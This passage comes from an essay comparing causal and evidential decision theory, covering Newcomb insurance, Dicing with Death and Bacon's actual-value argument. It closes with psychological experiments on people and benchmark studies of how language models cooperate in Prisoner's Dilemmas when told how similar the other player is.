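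In a forum post, a researcher called Abram constructs a related Dutch book and says that both theories lead to inconsistent choices over time, but that only the causal theory is vulnerable to this scheme. Abram is unsure how much weight such arguments deserve.

### Newcomb insurance

Causalists like to tell a one-boxer that she could have done better whatever the predictor did. Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance" is meant to show that this is also true of causalists. In his version the transparent box is empty and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before opening anything, you must bet on whether she predicted your choice correctly. A bet that she was right wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Your total winnings are:

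| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the predictor is right 80 percent of the time. Once you have taken your boxes, betting that she was right is worth 0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75 = $5, and betting that she was wrong is worth −$5, so evidentialists and causalists both bet that she was right. A causalist who foresees this takes one box if she initially thinks the predictor probably expected her to take one box, and otherwise takes both.

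The causalist takes both boxes and bets that the predictor was right. She could have done better, because taking one box and betting that the predictor was wrong always pays $50 more. The evidentialist, who takes one box and bets that the predictor was right, could also have made $50 more by taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong. Ahmed accepts this, because he wants to show only that the "could have done better" complaint doesn't favor causalists.

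Neal replies that nobody could run this game without simulating the players' thoughts. If you use causal decision theory to choose a whole plan in advance, you will consider only the two plans in which you bet that the predictor was wrong, since each of the others is worse than one of these. As in Death in Damascus, leaning toward either plan makes the other look better. Neal imagines a button that switches your choice and a timer that runs out at a moment you can't predict. You keep pressing the button, so your final choice is effectively random, and a predictor who relies on statistics can't be right 80 percent of the time.

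Neal argues that if the predictor simulates your thoughts almost perfectly, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend taking one box and betting that the predictor was right, which pays about $125. But he doubts that a simulation could follow such unstable deliberation closely enough.

This reply doesn't clearly cover the causalist who foresees how she will bet. Her choice settles, because leaning toward one box makes her more confident that the predictor expected it, which makes taking one box look better still. Neal notices this and wonders whether she would really let her first impressions decide, but he doesn't pursue the question. Ahmed also doesn't need a game that someone could actually run, because if "you could have done better" is a good objection in principle, it should apply in imagined cases too.

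### Dicing with Death

In another of Ahmed's cases, you can pay to become unpredictable. Death has predicted whether you will be in Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting in the predicted city. For a small fee, a merchant will toss a coin to decide where you go. Death can predict whether you will accept the offer but not how the coin will land. According to the blog post *Dicing with death*, the toss should reduce your chance of dying from about 1 to 1/2.

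Causal decision theory never recommends paying. Let q be your credence that Death is in Aleppo, and suppose surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0.

Go to Aleppo: 10 × (1 − q)

Go to Damascus: 10 × q

Toss the coin: 5 − the fee

The values of the two cities always add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more, which is more than the coin is worth.

Lu accepts the calculation but denies that you ought to pay. If you can randomize in your head, or toss the penny you would have given the merchant, you don't need to buy randomness. If you can't, Lu asks how Death could know where you will go. Causal deliberation ends with the two cities tied, so Death could simulate your reasoning perfectly and still not know how you will break the tie. Lu's question is fair for agents who break ties at random, but Death could easily predict an agent who always breaks them alphabetically.

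Lu also compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99 percent of shots, and you have a gadget that randomizes the direction of your kick but leaves a small scar on your hand. In one case, the goalkeeper watches your muscles and face until you kick, so you should obviously use the gadget. In the other, he decides which way to dive when you step onto the pitch, and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks you shouldn't use the gadget here, because it can't affect a decision the goalkeeper has already made. On this view, people want to buy the coin toss because they imagine Death is still watching them.

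This may well explain the intuition, but an evidentialist won't agree about the goalkeeper with closed eyes. If he does save 99 percent of ordinary shots, people who use the gadget score about fifty times as often as people who don't. Lu concedes that causalists will do badly against Death if the case is possible and they can't randomize for free, but blames the situation rather than the theory. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares instead use the case to argue that causalists' dependency hypotheses leave out something important, and to motivate functional decision theory.

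### Actual value and free information

The philosopher Andrew Bacon argued in 2022 that causal decision theory alone maximizes the expectation of actual value. The actual value of an act is, roughly, how good the outcome would in fact be if you did it. In Newcomb's problem, that depends on what is already in the opaque box. Since you don't know its contents, you average the act's value over the two possibilities, weighted by your credences, which gives the causal formula.

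Bacon also argues that nothing plays the role of actual value in Jeffrey's theory. A simple example shows the difficulty. Imagine two sets of credences. On one, you are 90 percent likely to take one box, and the million is certainly there. On the other, you are 10 percent likely to take one box, and the opaque box is certainly empty. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 on one set and nothing on the other. If you merge the two sets equally, the expectation of any fixed quantity must be halfway between its two original values, so one-boxing should be worth $500,000. But Jeffrey's formula gives

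(0.45 ÷ 0.5) × $1,000,000 = $900,000

because taking one box is evidence for the set on which the million is there.

An evidentialist can reply that V measures how welcome the news of an act would be, and was never meant to be an average of this kind. The argument also depends on how we understand "if you did it". Someone who accepts Horgan's backtracking counterfactuals, and thinks the predictor never errs, will say that one-boxing has an actual value of $1,000,000 even when the box is empty. Bacon's standard therefore favors two-boxing only if we already accept the usual reading of counterfactuals.

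On the usual view of the value of information, free information shouldn't make you expect to do worse, because you can always ignore it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nielsen (2024) shows that only causal decision theory satisfies this principle.

An evidentialist violates this principle when she refuses the free genetic test. In the earlier example, she expects $299,000 less with the test than without it, because the result would lead her to take both boxes. She would therefore pay up to that much to avoid a compulsory test. But if she pays $1,000 and takes one box, she ends up with $1,000 less than if she had taken the test and still taken one box. Her payment is much like the causalist's on Monday, since each pays to prevent a later choice that her own theory would recommend.

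The principle sounds neutral, and I find it more troubling for evidentialists than the appeal to actual value. Still, evidentialists can point out that people who avoid the test leave with more money on average. To treat avoiding the test as a mistake, causalists have to compare people who have the same gene, and evidentialists reject that comparison for someone who doesn't yet know which gene she has.

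### Imposing a theory on everyone

Sjölander looks for a standard that applies to whole theories, and imagines a policymaker who can influence how people make decisions, perhaps through education. For each theory d, the policymaker asks what the average utility in the population would be if everyone followed d, which Sjölander writes as E(U(d)).

On this measure, causal decision theory always does at least as well as evidential decision theory if agents have accurate models of whatever their theory tells them to calculate, and if the theory they follow affects their utility only through their acts. On the same assumptions, Sjölander's personal theory, which tailors the act to the individual, does best.

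Newcomb's problem can violate the assumption that a theory matters only through the acts it produces. Following a particular theory might change your eye movements or brain activity, and the predictor might notice. Let Δ be how much more likely she is to predict two boxes if the policymaker imposes causal rather than evidential decision theory. Imposing the causal theory gains each person $1,000 from the transparent box and loses Δ × $1,000,000 from the opaque one. It does better only if

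Δ < $1,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 0.001

If the predictor looks only at people's age and education, Δ is zero and followers of causal decision theory earn $1,000 more. If she would predict two boxes for 90 percent of people who follow the causal theory and 10 percent of those who follow the evidential one, the causal group averages $101,000 and the evidential group $900,000. Sjölander assumes here that theories recommending the same act lead to the same predictions, and notes that a theory that randomizes sometimes beats both.

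This measure is causal because it depends on what would happen if someone intervened. But the policymaker intervenes on which theory people follow, before the prediction is made, so the measure can favor a theory that recommends taking one box. A causalist can accept that result for the same reason she can approve of training herself to take one box, and she can still take both when they are in front of her. An evidentialist might prefer to compare people who already follow each theory. One-boxers could then end up richer even when Δ is zero, because whatever the predictor looks at may also influence which theory people follow.

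Sjölander's models don't include interactions between agents, but if the measure were extended to twins, it would imply that the policymaker should impose a theory that tells them to cooperate, since her intervention changes what both twins do. A causalist twin can agree with the policymaker and still defect, because the twin's own decision changes only what that twin does.

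## How people and language models choose in these problems

Psychologists and computer scientists have tested how people and language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) choose in problems like these. The results can't show which choice is right, because even if most people take one box, they may be mistaken. The results still bear on the debate, because both sides appeal to what people find obvious, as Ahmed did when he asked people in pubs about Suzie's bet.

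Someone who acts on a correlation may be reasoning as an evidentialist, but she may also care about the other player, think that her act causes the outcome, or be repeating an answer she has heard before. An experiment can distinguish these explanations only if they predict different choices in at least one of its conditions.

### Cold water and elections

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but don't cause it. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water, exercise, and then put it back in the water. According to *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students thought the study was about athletics and health. Some learned that people with a long life expectancy tolerate cold water better after exercise, and others learned that they tolerate it worse. On the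 second trial, the students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had learned was linked to long life.

This resembles the smoking lesion, with a healthy constitution in place of the lesion. Because the two groups heard opposite stories, practice and tiredness can't explain the result. But the students may have thought their tolerance affected their health, or they may have wanted to please the experimenters. Their expectations could also have changed how much the water hurt. A useful control would be a third group told that a shift in tolerance goes with something they don't care about, such as their blood type. If their tolerance shifted just as much, wanting good news wouldn't be the explanation.

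Calling the students evidentialists is also problematic. If a student keeps her arm in the water specifically to get a sign of good health, her tolerance is little evidence of it, just as quitting smoking to avoid cancer is no evidence that you lack Fisher's gene. Her tolerance can reassure her only if she doesn't notice her motive, so psychologists usually discuss the experiment as an example of self-deception.

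Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, explain such cases by distinguishing intervening from observing: people intervene, but treat their act as something they merely observed when that supports a flattering conclusion. Sloman and colleagues expected this only when a situation is vague enough to allow both descriptions, and they tested the idea in four experiments with a dot-tracking task. A convinced evidentialist wouldn't need the vagueness, so varying it is a good way to distinguish her from someone who is deceiving herself.

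In Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment, 315 undergraduates each read one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory in an election. Only one theory let students imagine that by voting they could induce like-minded people to vote too. Students who read that theory were more likely to say they would vote, although a single vote had the same causal effect under both theories.

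This is the reasoning Leslie recommends to voters, but the students may instead have felt more loyalty to their side when its turnout seemed to matter. To separate these explanations, you could tell students that everyone else on their side has already voted by mail. A student's own vote is evidence about the turnout if it is still secret, but not if it has been published. In the second case, evidential reasoning no longer gives her a reason to vote, but loyalty might.

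### One box or two?

*The implicit decision theory of non-philosophers* (Greene, Latham and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier results on Newcomb's problem. It counts 652 replies from readers of *Scientific American*, 74 percent of which favored one box. These readers had chosen to write in and had just read an argument for each side. In the first controlled study, run by MacCrimmon and Larson in 1979, 17 of 19 people took one box, though some of them may have thought their choice could affect the earlier prediction.

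Shafir and Tversky tried to prevent that misunderstanding in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) by using the fictitious computer program that Neal discusses. Still, 65 percent of their 40 participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence the outcome even though they don't believe they can. But they reached this diagnosis by assuming that nobody has a reason to take one box unless causes can run backward, and evidentialists reject that assumption.

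Greene and colleagues wanted larger samples and questions that checked whether people had understood the problem. Most people took one box in their first study, but most took both in their second, which did more to rule out backward causation. Greene and colleagues suggest that the more firmly an experiment excludes backward causation, the more people will take both boxes. If so, many one-boxers in the earlier studies were confused about causes. Alternatively, stressing that people's choices can't affect the box may also point them toward the dominance argument. An experiment could test this by keeping the story the same, asking people afterward whether their choice could have affected the prediction, and counting only those who say no.

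The people who took both boxes weren't necessarily causalists either. A causalist who has forgotten her choice should hope to learn that she took one box, as Horwich complained, even though she would choose both. Greene and colleagues found that their two-boxers didn't distinguish between what they would choose and what they would like to learn they had chosen. Some of them may not have noticed that their choice was evidence about the money.

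Philosophers lean toward two-boxing, unlike most of the earlier samples. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, as Greene and colleagues report it, about 40 percent accepted or leaned toward two-boxing and about 31 percent accepted or leaned toward one-boxing. The rest were undecided, didn't know the problem or held some other view. Philosophers may be better at distinguishing causes from evidence, but many of them also learned the standard arguments from two-boxers. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, raises the same concern about exposure among the forum's own readers, since nearly every post there on decision theory had argued for or assumed one-boxing. To measure the effect of exposure, researchers would have to give newcomers the arguments in a random order and record their answers after each one.

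These studies asked people to imagine a predictor, but *Real-world implementation of Newcomb’s thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* describes an experiment in which researchers used people's mouse movements to predict their decisions before they made them, with 73 percent accuracy. That is well above the 50.05 percent at which evidentialists and causalists start to disagree, but overall accuracy can be high even when a person's choice is no evidence about the prediction. If 73 percent of people take one box, a predictor who always guesses "one box" is right 73 percent of the time.

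### When you don't know what the other player did

Shafir and Tversky also studied the Prisoner's Dilemma. Many of their participants defected both when they knew that the other player had defected and when they knew that she had cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know what she had done. This seems to violate the sure-thing principle, which is that if you would make the same choice whether or not something is true, you should also make that choice when you don't know whether it's true.

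The condition in which people know that the other player cooperated is a useful control. If people cooperated out of kindness or fairness, they should have been happy to cooperate in return. An evidentialist who thought the players were similar enough would behave as these people did. Once she knows what the other player did, her own choice is no longer evidence about it, so she defects, as in Ahmed's reply to Pollock.

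*The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games* (Croson, 1999) makes the evidential explanation less likely. Croson asked players what they believed the other player would do, rather than telling them what the other had done, and found the same effect. Stating a guess gives a player no new information, so it shouldn't change an evidentialist's choice. Croson also found the effect in a game that isn't a dilemma. Shafir and Tversky's own explanation fits these results better. They think that people who are uncertain often fail to work through what they would do in each case, and that having to consider a particular case changes their answer.

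### Questions for language models

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released multiple-choice questions for language models about Newcomb-like problems. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples. One tests capability by asking whether Alice should wear a sleep mask when she faces Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Another tests attitudes by asking what you should do in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. A third describes a gene that causes heart attacks and makes people wake up late, and asks whether waking up late causes heart attacks.

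The gene question is a good check for whether a model mistakes correlation for causation. A model that answers that waking up late is harmless but recommends cooperating with the copy isn't simply making that mistake.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models gave answers more favorable to evidential decision theory. According to Kundu and colleagues, Anthropic reported the same trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. Perhaps better reasoning leads models to the evidential answer, or perhaps more capable models have absorbed more of the online writing that favors one-boxing. The letter about termites could help distinguish these explanations, because an evidentialist pays, while the functional decision theorists who wrote much of that material refuse. A new problem with the same structure would be a better test, since the models couldn't have read the answer.

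### Telling models how similar they are

Kundu and colleagues tested what models do when they learn how similar the other player is. They used nine models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B and the older GPT-4o. They chose the models partly to keep costs down and collected ten answers for each setting.

In the main game, a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each model was told to maximize its own points. It was also told that the other agent's decision-making was X percent similar to its own, with X ranging from 0 to 100. Similarity here meant how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem.

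When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When they included a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, first reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent similarity, in 70 percent of cases, and never at 100 percent. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

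Many of the models' written explanations contain an evidential calculation. Suppose the other player reaches the same conclusion as you with probability s, and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2s. Defecting is worth 1, because the other player defects whether or not they reach the same conclusion, so you should cooperate if s is more than 1/2. A few explanations are based instead on the assumption that a player who doesn't match you does the opposite, which raises the threshold to 3/4.

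GPT-5.4 mini reasoned like the causalist who answered Drescher, and concluded that two players who reason alike will both defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same argument when it defected at 100 percent similarity.

### Evidence or fellow feeling?

Kundu and colleagues changed the payoffs to see whether the models would adjust. The evidential threshold fell to 1/5 when the payoffs were 5 for mutual cooperation and 6 for defecting alone, and to 1/10 when they were 10 and 11. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma reached almost full cooperation at scores between 10 and 30 percent. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or by 10 doesn't change the threshold, and it made no real difference to their choices. This counts against the idea that the models were reciting a memorized answer to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

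However, it doesn't rule out fellow feeling. Suppose a model gives no weight to evidence in choosing, but values each of the other player's points at s times one of its own, where s is their similarity. In the original game, the model loses 1 point by cooperating and the other player gains 2, so the model should cooperate if 2s is more than 1. In the changed games, the other player gains 5 or 10, so the thresholds are 1/5 and 1/10. These are the same as the evidential thresholds.

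Shafir and Tversky's control would show whether a model cooperates because it cares about similar players or because it treats its own choice as evidence of the other player's. The experimenter would tell the model that the other player is 100 percent similar and has already cooperated. The model should still cooperate if the first explanation is right and defect if the second is.

The models' explanations support the evidential reading. Kundu and colleagues had another language model check them for 17 kinds of justification. Maximizing one's own payoff was an important justification for every model, and concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. At high similarity, up to 96 percent of explanations appealed to "superrationality", the idea that players in the same position will probably reach the same decision. But a model's written reasoning isn't a perfect guide to what produced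 its choice, and the instructions told the models to maximize their own points.

Kundu and colleagues also cite work by Za, Panos and Cuheln, who found that cooperation depends on whether a model expects the other player to share its reasoning, not on whether they are the same model, which is hard to explain as models favoring copies of themselves.

### Misreading the signal

Other results suggest that the models weren't just calculating. In another game, three players could each keep 1 point or contribute it. Every contribution grew by half and was then shared equally, so each player got 0.5 points from it. If each of the other two matches your contribution with probability s, you give up 1 point by contributing and expect to get 0.5 + s back. The threshold is again 1/2, but only Gemini cooperated at high rates from 60 percent similarity onward. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than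 42 percent of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. Kundu and colleagues correctly note that at 50 percent similarity, both of the others will join you only a quarter of the time, but you don't need both, because you get points from each contribution separately.

The remaining games were Stag Hunt, where cooperating brings a high reward only if both players do it; Chicken, where two drivers approach each other head-on; and the Traveler's Dilemma, where two sellers are tempted to undercut each other. In Chicken, Gemma always drove straight when the similarity was 0 percent, apparently assuming that a completely different player would swerve. But a similarity of 0 percent could just as well mean that the two choices are unrelated, in which case driving straight is dangerous.

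The wording also affected the models' choices. "30 percent different" should mean the same as "70 percent similar", but when the instructions described differences, Claude always defected and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when they were told only that someone had computed a similarity score, not what it was.

Kundu and colleagues then told the models where the score supposedly came from. The sources included moral dilemmas, a personality test, very hard academic questions, the Newcomb-like questions and sequences of random coin tosses or die rolls. The source made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated the random sequences as irrelevant, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. People can behave similarly. In a 2004 study that Kundu and colleagues mention, people were more helpful to strangers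 who shared their birthday.

The instructions partly explain this apparent superstition. They described the score as a measure of how similarly the two agents reason, even when it came from coin tosses, so a model that trusted the description had a reason to cooperate. A fairer control would report how well the coin tosses matched and let the model decide what that showed.

Finally, Kundu and colleagues replaced the invented scores with real ones for five of the models. They measured how often two models gave the same answers, and separately had each model judge its similarity to another from that model's answers and explanations. The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma knowing only the score. Mutual defection pays 1 and mutual cooperation 2, and the average payoffs were:

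| Source of the score | Measured agreement | Models' own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Hard academic questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| Newcomb-like questions | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality test | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The models rarely gave the same answers to the academic questions, so they almost always defected when they saw a similarity score based on those answers. When they judged their similarity themselves, they rated each other as much more alike and cooperated far more.

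Higher payoffs don't show that the scores were good evidence. Except for measured agreement on the academic questions, all the scores were between 62 and 99 percent, including those for GPT-5.4 mini, which had defected at every level of similarity. A model that cooperates with GPT-5.4 mini because of a high score gets nothing. An evidentialist would want to know how often two models make the same choice in this game, and agreement about personality or morals is a poor measure of this.
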